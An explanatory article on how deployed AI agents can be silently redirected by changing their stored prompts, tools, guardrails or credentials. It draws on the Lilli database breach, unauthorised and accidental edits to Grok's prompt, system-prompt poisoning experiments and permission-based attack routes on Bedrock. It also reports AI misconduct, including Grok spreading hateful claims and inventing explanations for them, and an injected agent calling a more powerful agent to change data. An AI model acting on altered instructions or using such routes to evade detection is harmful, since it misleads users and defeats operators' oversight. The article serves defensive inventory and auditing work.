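# Compromised agent-building platforms and the silent redirection of deployed AI agents

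## How a platform's settings steer a deployed agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses instructions and tools to carry out tasks. A tool is a function or service that the model can call, such as a database query or an email sender. Many organisations build their agents on an agent-building platform, which is software that stores each agent's instructions, tools and credentials (the keys and passwords that open other services) and often runs the agent. An agent's configuration consists of these stored items, the choice of model, the knowledge sources and the safety settings. Anyone who can change the configuration can change what the agent does without altering the model itself and without the agent's users noticing. Redirection means changing the configuration so that a deployed agent serves someone else's purpose while appearing to work as usual.

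Agent-building platforms come in four overlapping kinds. In a workflow builder, a person draws the agent on a canvas as a set of connected steps. Automation platforms such as Zapier connect office applications and can place a language model between them. n8n, which organisations can run on their own servers, fits both descriptions. Cloud agent services, such as those of Amazon Web Services (AWS), store and run the agent in the provider's data centres. The fourth kind is the notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. *Don't Vibe Code, Do Skele-Code* (2026) presents a notebook in which subject experts build agent workflows without programming.

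### A refund agent, from the screen to a live run

In a hypothetical example, an employee of an online shop uses n8n to build an agent that handles refund requests. On the canvas, she places a trigger that starts the workflow when an email arrives, followed by an agent step. According to n8n's *AI Agent*, that step needs a chat model and at least one tool. She connects three tools, which look up orders, request refunds from the payment provider, and send email. In the system message field, she types standing instructions to check the order, follow the returns policy, refund up to €100, and pass anything larger to a colleague. n8n sends this text, the system prompt, to the agent before the conversation starts.

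So far she has produced text and settings, and n8n saves them within about five seconds of each edit. n8n's *Understand the database* describes one table for saved workflows, another for their previous versions, and a third for credentials. The default database is SQLite, which keeps everything in a single file. n8n's *Set a custom encryption key* describes encryption only for the credentials. The software encrypts them before saving, using a key that it generates at first launch and keeps on the server.

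An editor's changes to an n8n workflow remain a draft until she presses "Publish". After that, live runs use the published version regardless of later edits, according to n8n's *Save and publish workflows*. Before version 2.0, saving an active workflow made the changes live immediately. n8n still republishes automatically if an editor changes only the workflow's general settings.

When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the trigger fires and n8n loads the published workflow. It sends the model the system prompt, the customer's message and a description of each tool. The model returns a request to look up the order. n8n runs the lookup with the stored database login and sends the result to the model. The model next requests a refund of €34, and n8n calls the payment provider with the stored key. A last round produces the email. If the shop saves its runs, the database keeps a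 record of this one, including the workflow as it was at the time.

On every run, the model receives the shop's rules as text from a database. An edit to that text therefore takes effect on the first run after the edit is published, with no retraining or new software.

Cloud services arrange the storage differently. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Agents works*, when a builder "prepares" an agent, the service packages its parts and keeps the resulting prompts in a prompt store. It fetches them when a user sends a message. The shop's website would call an alias, a label that points to one numbered version of the agent. Each version is a fixed snapshot, but an administrator can point the alias at another version, which AWS's *Deploy an agent* recommends for quick reversals. A different version of the agent then answers, with no change to the website's code.

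According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and points them to its successor, AgentCore. In AgentCore, the builder declares the agent as a list of settings, and AWS advertises that adding a tool is "a config change, not a code rewrite". AWS's *Models and instructions* explains that a single call can override the stored model, prompt or tools without changing the stored definition. A reviewer who reads only that definition therefore cannot tell what a particular run used.

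### What each setting governs

The system prompt sets the agent's task, rules and limits. The refund agent's €100 ceiling is only a sentence in the prompt, so editing that sentence changes the limit unless the payment provider enforces its own. An agent may also have more than one prompt. Amazon's older service has four base templates, for checking the input, choosing actions, answering from documents and formatting the reply, and a builder can edit each of them.

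The chosen model interprets all this text, so the choice affects how reliably the agent follows its rules. It can also determine which company receives the customers' messages. n8n lets the builder name a fallback model in case the main one fails, and the fallback deserves the same scrutiny because it may go unused for months.

Tools determine what actions the agent can take. Each tool has a description, which the model uses to decide when to call it, and connection settings, which specify where the platform sends the call. Editing the refund tool's description can make the agent use it more freely, and editing a tool's connection settings can send order data to a different server. An attacker can also leave these settings alone and corrupt the service behind the tool. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists that attack separately, in *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, though its definition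 includes altered tool descriptions, which are settings on a platform.

Knowledge sources are the documents that the agent searches before it answers. If the refund agent takes its return periods from a policy file, replacing that file changes its decisions even if the prompt stays the same.

Safety settings include filters on inputs and outputs (AWS calls them guardrails) and steps at which a person must approve an action. They limit what the other settings can make the agent do, but on many platforms the same person can edit both.

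Credentials determine whose authority the agent acts with and how far that authority extends. Encryption protects them from being read, but the platform has to decrypt them for every legitimate run. Someone who can edit the refund workflow can therefore use the payment key without ever seeing it. The key's permissions limit what a changed agent could do with it, whatever the agent's prompt contains.

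Configuration can also include items beyond these six. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* includes the environment variables that control how an agent runs and "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts.

### How people put real workflows together

The refund agent is simpler than much of what people build. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined the exported files of 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model. These files record each step, its parameters and its connections. The model's main task was writing text in 31% of the workflows, extracting information in 18%, and planning or multi-step execution in 17%. Only 23% of the workflows ran in a straight line. The rest branched, looped or consisted of several parts, so the model's output typically fed further steps before anything left the platform.

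Of 8,849 AI components with attached parts, 37% had only a chat model attached, though this group includes simple processing chains as well as agents. Another 8% had a model, memory and tools, as a fuller agent would.

Tang and colleagues traced a path from the model's output to an outside service, such as email, messaging or a database, in 4,101 workflows (68%). In 1,592 of these, they detected no intermediate check before the output reached the service. They found a human approval step on such a path in 167 workflows (2.78% of the total).

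The 2.78% figure depends on the counting rules. A whole workflow was classed as human-controlled if just one path required approval, which overstates human control. But only explicit approval steps counted, so a workflow that leaves a draft in someone's mailbox would not qualify. Nor would the refund agent, because its rule about larger sums is in the prompt, not in a workflow step. Public templates also lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, and companies may add approvals to their private versions. The study is therefore good evidence of how people design public workflows, but weaker evidence of what a bank runs. Still, if designs like these are at all common in production, an agent with a changed prompt would usually act on the outside world before any person saw the result.

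### Configuration changes and their neighbours

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its entry AML.T0081, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, begins, "Adversaries may modify the configuration files for AI agents on a system." The definition covers changing the system prompt, knowledge sources and the settings of connected tools, and disabling controls such as human oversight. According to the entry, the change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration.

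The wording about files fits an agent on a developer's laptop better than a platform that keeps its settings in a database. Other entries cover such platforms better. One on stolen browser sessions, added to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) in June 2026, mentions manipulating agent configuration through agent control panels.

MITRE rates AML.T0081 as "Demonstrated", which *Updates* (2025) defines as shown to work in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack by friendly testers) or on a realistic system. The next grade, "Realized", requires use by an attacker in a real incident. The rating reflects what the editors of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue, have on file, so it gives little indication of how often the technique is used.

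People often confuse changing an agent's configuration with prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. A customer who plants an instruction to the agent in a refund email is attempting prompt injection, whereas someone who edits the agent's system prompt is changing its configuration. According to *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025), an injected user prompt compromises the answer to that input or to similar ones, while an altered system prompt can affect all later users.

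They also give a formal definition. Let *s* be the original system prompt, *s′* the altered one, *x* a user's request and *f* the model's response. The alteration counts as poisoning if there is a non-empty set *X* of requests such that

*f*(*s′*, *x*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *x*) for every *x* in *X*.

Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it also covers an honest correction that improves one answer. Whether an edit is tampering or maintenance depends on whether the right person approved it, which comparing outputs can't show. But the definition is useful because it recognizes that *X* can be very small. An altered prompt may change the answers to only one kind of request and leave nearly all the others as they were.

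Two related attacks are poisoning an agent's memory (the notes that some agents carry from one conversation to the next) and tampering with the model itself. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* defines such tampering as changing the model's weights (the learned numbers that produce its behaviour), changing its architecture or hiding malicious code in it.

| | What the attacker must reach | How long the effect lasts | Whom it reaches |
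|---|---|---|---|
| Changed configuration | An account, server or database with write access to the agent's settings | Until someone restores the setting | All users of the agent, and all agents that share the setting |
| Prompt injection | Something that the agent reads, such as an email | Usually one run or conversation | Users whose requests bring in the planted text |
| Poisoned memory | A conversation or document from which the agent saves a note | Later sessions, until someone deletes the note | Usually one user |
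| Tampered model | The model's files, or whoever supplies them | Until someone replaces the model | Every agent and user that relies on that copy |

The rows overlap. MITRE notes that text planted in a shared document store can remain there for a long time and affect many users. A poisoned message in a shared chat channel can influence the agent's replies to everyone there. How long memory lasts depends on the product. The memory that n8n attaches to its agent does not persist between sessions, so a poisoned note would disappear when the session ends. An attacker may also use several techniques in turn. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes prompt injection as a way to alter an agent's behaviour, and configuration changes or poisoned context as ways to keep control of it.

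Changing an agent's configuration requires more access than prompt injection, but the effects last longer and reach further. The attacker doesn't always need control of the whole server, since write access to the place where the prompts are stored can be enough. This danger came to light with Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey.

### Why nobody may notice

Suppose someone raises the refund agent's limit from €100 to €1,000 and removes the sentence about the colleague. The model and the server's software are unchanged, so a virus scanner has no foreign program to find. The payment provider still receives a valid key from the usual address, with a request in the usual form. The customer with the cracked kettle still gets €34 and a polite email. Only a line of stored text has changed. A hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the model or the software would be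 the same as before, so attestation, the evidence of what an agent is running, has to cover the configuration too.

The model is also unlikely to object, because the operator's genuine instructions arrive in the system prompt too, and nothing in the text shows who wrote it. Guo and Cai found that altered system prompts worked without any jailbreak (a trick to get past a model's safety training). A model might still refuse a flagrantly harmful order, but a higher refund limit looks like ordinary business policy. Filters against prompt injection do not help much either, because they inspect incoming data, and the customer's email contains no attack.

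A silent change can still leave a record. n8n keeps previous versions of a workflow, and a saved run includes the workflow as it was at the time. In Amazon's older service, the operator can switch on a trace that contains the full prompt sent to the model at each step. Anyone who knew that the approved limit was €100 could spot the raised limit in either record.

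## Judging the danger: what happens when an agent's instructions are changed

The refund agent is a made-up example, so it can't show whether outsiders reach stored prompts in practice, whether anyone alters them, or how closely a model follows the altered text. The best-known evidence that outsiders can reach stored prompts is a break-in at McKinsey. The best-documented alteration is an edit to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Researchers have measured in experiments how altered prompts affect a model's answers.

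### The database behind McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, and its staff of more than 40,000 use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, used its AI agent to attack the system. The agent started without a password and, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, could read and write to the entire production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack cost $20 in model time.

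The agent found 22 entry points that required no login. One had a SQL injection flaw, a type known since the 1990s, in which an outsider's input becomes part of a database command. CodeWall reported that 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files were accessible. It also found 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including system prompts and safety rules. CodeWall added that Lilli's prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could have rewritten them through the same flaw without a new software release.

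CodeWall did not report rewriting any prompts, and it described its testing as the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and its scope. The claim that the prompts could be rewritten therefore rests on CodeWall's description of the database. The number of prompts that could be rewritten is also uncertain. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, referred in The Stack to "95 writable system prompts", but CodeWall listed the 95 configurations among its finds "beyond the database" and gave no separate count of the prompts inside it.

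In a statement of 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours of confirming it. By CodeWall's timeline, the warning went out on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the open entry points, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the technical documentation. McKinsey also said its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reports that, according to a person close to McKinsey, the files were in separate storage and "never at risk". It describes what CodeWall obtained as a list of file names.

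Outside commentators are more willing to accept that the flaw existed than that the break-in was as large as claimed. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, points out that CodeWall published no screenshots, hashes or sample requests. He also distinguishes the data an intruder could have reached from the data it opened or copied. CodeWall's figures mostly cover what could have been reached, and McKinsey's denial is about access to client data, so both accounts can be true. D'Angelo (2026), in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure Than a Model Jailbreak*, finds that the public record supports the general course of the break-in without proving every count or step.

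CodeWall had a commercial reason to play up the story, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* calls the hack a calling card. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before the two agreed on a publication date. If so, McKinsey could have corrected any false figures, though it has not publicly endorsed the published figures.

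### Would a rewritten prompt leave a trace?

CodeWall claimed that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", with no changed files and no unusual processes on the server. It is right about files and processes, because the change is a line of text in a database, but its claim about logs is too strong. Kiledjian objects that detection depends on whether the database logs changes, whether the organisation keeps versions of its configuration, and whether anyone looks for anomalies.

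Suppose an intruder had rewritten one of Lilli's prompts directly in the database. If auditing was switched on, the database would have recorded the edit, its time and the account that made it. That account might well have been the application's own, in which case the record wouldn't have identified the intruder. The web server may also have logged the request that carried the command. If Lilli saved the full prompt with each run, the execution traces (records of single runs) would have included the new text from the next question onwards. A backup from the day before the edit would still have contained the old wording.

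Version history is less dependable when an intruder writes directly to the database. Many applications save the previous version when someone makes an edit through the application, and a direct write can skip that step. An intruder who can write to the whole database may also be able to alter any history stored there.

McKinsey's statement covers client data but doesn't mention prompts or logs. That omission matters because Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and someone else could have found it in that time. No one has reported that this happened. But a finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the logs it is based on, and outsiders can't tell whether McKinsey compared its prompts with earlier copies.

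Lilli is therefore good evidence that a common flaw can give an outsider access to an agent's instructions, but it doesn't show how an altered Lilli would have behaved or how soon the consultants would have noticed. D'Angelo adds that prompts are only part of the exposure, because editing the data that governs document search can change which sources the assistant finds.

### The edit to Grok's prompt

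People on the social network X call up the Grok bot by tagging it in a reply to a post. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the bot's prompt. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The edit bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee. xAI did not name the person, publish the altered text or explain how the edit got past review. Nobody reported a break-in or a flaw in an agent-building platform. The case therefore counts as misuse of internal access, unlike the attacks in which outsiders broke into servers running n8n and Langflow, another workflow builder.

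Users noticed because the answers had nothing to do with their questions. Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photograph from a dog show and asking "is this true?" She got an answer about South African farmers.

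Golbeck told the Associated Press that the answers made nearly identical points whatever the question. Chatbot output normally varies, so she concluded that someone had hard-coded the response. She also thought the editor had made a mistake, because the response "was coming up a lot more often than it was supposed to". If she was right, the public found out about the edit because of that mistake.

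The visible effect lasted hours. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About 'White Genocide'* (2025) reports that Grok had stopped bringing up the subject by Wednesday afternoon and that most of the replies had been deleted. xAI published its explanation late on Thursday, giving a start time but no end time. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder raises the possibility that this was a side effect of the edit, but xAI did not say whether it was.

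Some users asked Grok what had happened. Its replies blamed a "rogue employee" and included text presented as the altered instructions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns against relying on either, since chatbots make up explanations. An operator who suspects a change needs the stored instructions or a trace of the run, because the agent's own account may be made up.

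xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### Two other changes to Grok

In February 2025, users discovered an earlier edit by reading Grok's prompt, which xAI had left open to inspection. The prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). The effect was an omission, so a user who asked who spreads misinformation and got a list without those two names would have had little reason to suspect the prompt.

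Grok may not have returned to its earlier answers after the text of its prompt was restored. Tests in April showed that it still avoided its earlier criticism of the two men, according to The Decoder, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as further training of the model. If that is correct, a published prompt shows only part of what shapes Grok's answers.

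On 7 July 2025, a software update brought discarded instructions back into use, and Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. xAI described this as an accident. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, less than two months after the company promised round-the-clock monitoring.

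xAI's staff experimented with the instructions to find the cause and eventually blamed three passages, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. One told the bot to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, lines like this led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to match the tone of hateful threads. A reviewer could easily have approved that sentence in a proposed edit, so reading a prompt is a weak way to predict its effects.

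xAI's new openness did not help either. As Willison found, one of the blamed lines did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. He put this down to the company copying prompts to GitHub by hand, a process "clearly not adequate for the job". Anyone who checked the public copy that week was checking a different text from the one the bot was running. By November 2025 xAI was publishing its prompts regularly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which found no such openness about Google DeepMind's and Meta's models.

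### Experiments with altered prompts

Using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker can change an agent's configuration through the agent itself. Instructions hidden in a web page led the agent to add to its own standing instructions, so a single prompt injection had a lasting effect.

Other experiments start with an already altered prompt and measure what the model then does. Guo and Cai, whose definition of system prompt poisoning appears above, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini. They used two standard sets of problems with checkable answers, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). In one setting, the share of correct answers fell from 93.2% to 0.8%.

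A fall of that size shows how completely a model can follow a bad system prompt, even when the user asks an honest question. It is weaker evidence of danger in a deployed agent, because staff would soon notice an assistant that gets almost every sum wrong. Guo and Cai found a weaker effect in interactive sessions, where the model sees the earlier turns of a conversation. The refund agent handles each email as a new run, so it resembles the more vulnerable case.

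The effect outlasts a single conversation because the platform sends the stored prompt on every run. Starting a new chat therefore doesn't help the user, and only someone with access to the stored prompt can end the effect.

A redirected agent would more likely answer a few chosen questions wrongly and the rest normally. In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) tested this with prompts optimised to make a model answer one question wrongly, however the user phrased it. They imagined an attacker offering such a prompt on a public marketplace, but it would work the same way if an intruder put it into a platform. They tested each of four small open models on 100 new phrasings of the chosen questions and 1,000 unrelated questions, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct answer.

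| Model | Chosen questions: hand-written prompt | Chosen questions: altered prompt | Other questions: hand-written prompt | Other questions: altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54 | 33 | 73 | 64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 97 | 33 | 85 | 67 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100 | 28 | 52 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95 | 35 | 57 | 50 |

In one example, the altered prompt made the DeepSeek model describe Christian Doppler, an Austrian physicist, as German. A reader who didn't know his nationality would have accepted that. Pham and Le also report that the attack worked on two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5, for about $2 per chosen question. Automated filters for unnatural text and spelling errors did not reliably catch the altered prompts.

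Pham and Le report losses of 6 to 18 points on unrelated questions, though they describe the damage to general ability as minimal. They attribute the larger losses to a trade-off in which steering a model's belief about one subject also shifts its beliefs about related ones. An organisation might not notice a ten-point loss in daily use, since few score their agents' answers.

An attacker who changes an agent's instructions may aim to collect users' personal information rather than make the agent give wrong answers. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) compares an ordinary chatbot with versions whose system prompts instructed them to draw out personal details. One version asked directly, another appealed to the user's own benefit, and a third relied on reciprocity. The altered chatbots got users to disclose personal information with no change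 to the underlying model. Each answer from such a chatbot could be correct and helpful, so an accuracy test would not detect the change.

Pham and Le's work is closer to a companion study than a replication of Guo and Cai's, since it uses different models, tasks and prompts. All the models that Guo and Cai tested date from 2025 or earlier, and most of Pham and Le's are older still, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the models that organisations deploy at the end of 2026. Better models may follow an altered prompt more faithfully, or they may more often refuse one that plainly harms the user. The July incident at xAI suggests that ordinary-looking instructions can do harm in a commercial product too, though that model also dates from 2025.

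### Which changes people notice

Altering an agent's prompt changes its answers to some set of requests. In May 2025, an altered prompt changed Grok's answers to a large share of what people asked it, and the new answers were obviously absurd. They were also public, so users could compare them and a reporter could collect examples within hours.

Lilli answers consultants in private chats and, according to CodeWall, receives more than 500,000 prompts a month. Suppose an attacker had changed Lilli's instructions to alter one answer in 10,000, perhaps whenever a consultant asked about a particular company. Consultants would then receive about 50 altered answers a month. If they recognised one in 50 of those as wrong, about one consultant a month would notice, and that person might simply ask again. These rates are invented, but at rates like these a change could affect consultants' work every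 week without anyone seeing a pattern.

Even a reader who spots an error may not suspect tampering. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) studies how one app inside ChatGPT can plant text that affects another. It argues that users are likely to attribute manipulated output to hallucination (a model making things up), which gives them less reason to report it as a security problem. The developer of an innocent app may get the blame. The argument also applies to altered prompts, since a wrong figure in a report looks the same whether the model made a mistake or followed an instruction to get it wrong.

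The danger also depends on who bears the loss. If someone raises the refund agent's limit, the customers who receive too much money won't complain, and the shop that pays may never read the emails. If the agent were told to refuse valid refunds, customers would complain within days. People who rely on an agent for facts they can't check, such as a consultant new to an industry, would struggle to notice a change whether it helped or hurt them.

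Complaints reveal changes that are frequent, out of place or harmful to the person reading the answer. The known cases are therefore skewed towards such changes and can't show how often less noticeable ones happen. Platformer expected later interventions to be subtler and more relevant to the conversation than the one in May 2025.

The February edit to Grok was quiet in this sense, and users caught it by reading the prompt. Checking the text works even if an edit affects only one answer in a million, because changing a single word changes the hash. But the check has to cover the prompt the agent is running. In July 2025, the public copy of Grok's instructions would have passed any such check while the bot was posting antisemitic remarks.

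## Listing the agents and everyone who can change them

Nobody can check the prompt of an agent they don't know about, so protecting agents starts with an inventory. It records each agent's platform, owner, models, tools and credentials, along with everyone and everything that can change the agent. That means staff, the suppliers that run the platform or its tools, and programs, which often have their own accounts on the platform.

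The refund agent's entry shows that it runs on n8n, that the employee who built it owns it, and that it uses an order database, a payment key and a mailbox. Finding everyone who can change the agent takes longer, because they include anyone who can overwrite the returns policy file, and some of those people may never have opened n8n.

### What Microsoft's list covers

Some platforms supply part of the inventory. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which lets staff build agents without writing code, gives each agent an identity in the company's account directory. The security firm Pluto Security built test agents in the product and found that any member of an organisation can retrieve the full list of these identities. An intruder who has taken over one employee's account can therefore get the list as easily as the security team can.

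The list does not show every agent. A builder can connect one agent to another so that the main agent passes some requests to it. Pluto Security found that Copilot Studio stores the connected agent as a component of the main one, without its own identity, so a company with one customer-service agent and four connected agents would see a single entry. The refund agent would not appear at all, because it runs on n8n.

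Each model needs its own entry in the inventory. In Pluto Security's tests, one message could pass through three models from two companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned the work, GPT-4.1 mini ran a prompt in one step, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a web browser. The builder sets each model separately, so an inventory with only one model field would miss two of them.

People with no account at the company can also change an agent if it uses outside tools. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other services. Copilot Studio fetches the tools' descriptions from the MCP server at the start of each new chat session and passes them to the model. Whoever runs that server can therefore change text that steers the agent without changing the company's own settings.

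### Shared editing in Copilot Studio

Builders in Copilot Studio have the Environment Maker role by default. Several makers can share one agent, and any of them can add a connected agent to it. According to Pluto Security, whoever adds the connected agent owns it, and the default role lets makers read only the components they own. The other makers therefore cannot read the connected agent's instructions, even though the main agent can send it requests and show its output to users.

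Suppose the refund agent ran on Copilot Studio and a colleague in marketing attached a connected agent that answers questions about discounts. The refund agent's owner would be responsible for the connected agent's replies but couldn't open its instructions. Even if she trusted her colleague completely, she couldn't check those instructions for honest mistakes.

To read every component, she would need a higher role such as System Customizer, which also gives access to all screenshots from agents that operate a browser, or Support User, which also gives access to all conversation transcripts. When Pluto Security had an agent fill in web forms, ordinary text was legible in the screenshots and a password was legible in the transcript. A company that wants someone to review every connected agent therefore has to trust that person with its users' data, and limiting the job to one or two named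 reviewers is a reasonable compromise.

Programs can hold these roles too. Pluto Security gave a program's account only the System Customizer role, and the program could then download another user's screenshots. A list of role holders that included only people would have left out that account.

### Permissions that amount to control on Amazon Bedrock

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI applications, an administrator grants each account narrow permissions, such as the right to update an agent. *Building and Scaling Secure Agentic AI Applications in AWS Bedrock*, a March 2026 study by the security company XM Cyber, examines what an attacker could do with these permissions. XM Cyber's article in The Hacker News describes eight attack routes, each starting from access the attacker already has. The table groups the routes by what they affect.

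| What the route affects | Access it presupposes | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | `UpdateAgent` or `CreateAgent` | Rewrite the agent's base prompt |
| Tools | The same, plus `CreateAgentActionGroup`; or the right to change the code behind an existing tool | Attach a new tool, or change what an existing one does |
| Shared prompts | `UpdatePrompt` | Alter a template that many agents and applications use |
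| Workflow steps | `UpdateFlow` | Add a step that copies data elsewhere, weaken a business rule, or change the encryption key |
| Safety settings | `UpdateGuardrail` or `DeleteGuardrail` | Weaken or remove the filters |
| Logs | The right to change logging settings, or to read or delete stored logs | Read users' prompts, send future logs elsewhere, or erase evidence |
| Knowledge sources | Read access to the documents, or credentials for the source system or the search index | Copy the documents, or take over the index |

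Some of these permissions don't let the holder change an agent. Someone who can only read the source documents can steal them but can't alter the agent's answers. Control of the search index is more serious, because the index determines what the agent finds. Access to the logs doesn't change the agent, but it can expose users' messages or let an attacker hide what they did by another route.

Reviewers could easily overlook the second way of changing tools. On AWS, the code behind a tool often runs in Lambda, a separate service with its own permissions. A developer who can update the function behind an order lookup can change the lookup's results without any Bedrock permission, so a review of Bedrock permissions alone would miss that developer.

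Several of the starting permissions give more control than the label "low-level" in The Hacker News article suggests. Anyone who can rewrite an agent's prompt has much of the control over that agent, however junior they are, but may not have all of it. If a website calls an alias in Amazon's older agent service, a rewritten draft reaches customers only after someone creates a new version and moves the alias to it. The inventory should therefore record who can move aliases as well as who can edit agents.

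AgentCore lets a caller override an agent's stored settings, so permission to call an agent there can include permission to redirect that call. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes rules that an owner can attach to an agent's runtime to limit who can access it and under what conditions.

None of the eight routes needs a software flaw in Bedrock. The platform makes the change because the account has permission, as it would for a legitimate administrator. AWS therefore has nothing to patch, and customers have to remove the permissions that their accounts don't need. This is slow because a developer may have received `UpdatePrompt` years ago as part of a broad role meant for something else, and removing it may break an automated release that nobody documented. Checking which permissions each account has used in recent months lowers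 that risk, though it can miss a task that runs once a year.

### The flaw in ServiceNow

Companies use ServiceNow's platform to run help desks and other internal services, and its AI agents can read and change the records there. In 2025, according to ServiceNow, a flaw in the platform let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. ServiceNow's description appears in *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. ServiceNow scored the flaw at 9.3 on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10.

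AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, showed that an outsider who knew an administrator's email address could run an agent with that administrator's rights. In the demonstration, the agent created a new administrator account. Anyone with such an account could presumably edit the agents as well.

On 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni's report, ServiceNow patched the flaw on most of the systems it hosts. Customers who run their own copies had to upgrade Now Assist AI Agents to version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 and the Virtual Agent API to 3.15.2 or 4.0.4. ServiceNow had no evidence of attacks before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA also lists exploitation as "none".

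ServiceNow had shipped the agent in the demonstration to every customer as an example. The agent had a tool that could create records in any table, and ServiceNow removed the agent after the report. A customer who listed only the agents its own staff had built would have missed this one. AppOmni also found that an active agent could run even if no one had made it available in a chat channel. An inventory therefore has to include samples, tests and abandoned projects. AppOmni advises companies to approve agents formally and retire the ones they no longer use.

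AppOmni also studied how ServiceNow's agents work together. By default, the platform grouped agents into teams whose members could find and call each other. In tests that CyberScoop describes, a user with few rights planted text in a record, and the agent that read it called a more powerful agent to change data. This was prompt injection, and no one had edited either agent. ServiceNow called the behaviour intentional and clarified its documentation. An agent's inventory entry should therefore name the other agents it can call, because it can use their tools indirectly.

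### Breaches at the supplier

Even if a company limits the permissions of every role it controls, it still depends on whoever runs the platform. Trigger.dev runs agents and workflows for other companies. Its chief technology officer, Allam (2026), announced in *Security Disclosure* on 1 November 2026 that an attacker had gained access to the environment variables of some customer organisations. Applications usually keep service keys and database passwords in these settings. Trigger.dev had blocked the exploit and emailed the owners of the affected accounts.

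Allam did not say whether the attacker had changed any workflows. The announcement is consistent with a theft that changed none, and no published evidence points to tampering. But the stolen keys could have let the attacker affect agents without editing their workflows. If a customer had kept a key to its code repository among the variables, the attacker could have altered code that an agent later ran. With a database password, the attacker could have changed the records that an agent reads. Customers can find out whether any of this happened only by comparing their workflows with a copy kept elsewhere and checking the logs of every service whose key was exposed.

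Trigger.dev had also fixed an earlier flaw, which it has not linked to the November breach. NVD's *CVE-2026-73658 Detail* describes a missing ownership check, which meant that one customer's key could be used to access another customer's stored task data.

The attacker probably wanted keys more than control of anyone's agents. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) places the breach among several in which hackers stole AI access tokens to run models at other people's expense. Railway, a hosting company attacked on 20 and 21 October, suspected a similar motive. *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) ties that attack to a series aimed at companies that supply AI models. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) says the attacker decrypted the variables of at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

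Railway told all its customers to replace their keys and paused deployments while it investigated, so customers could not release new versions of their software. A customer with an agent on Railway would have had to revoke a stolen key at the service that issued it.

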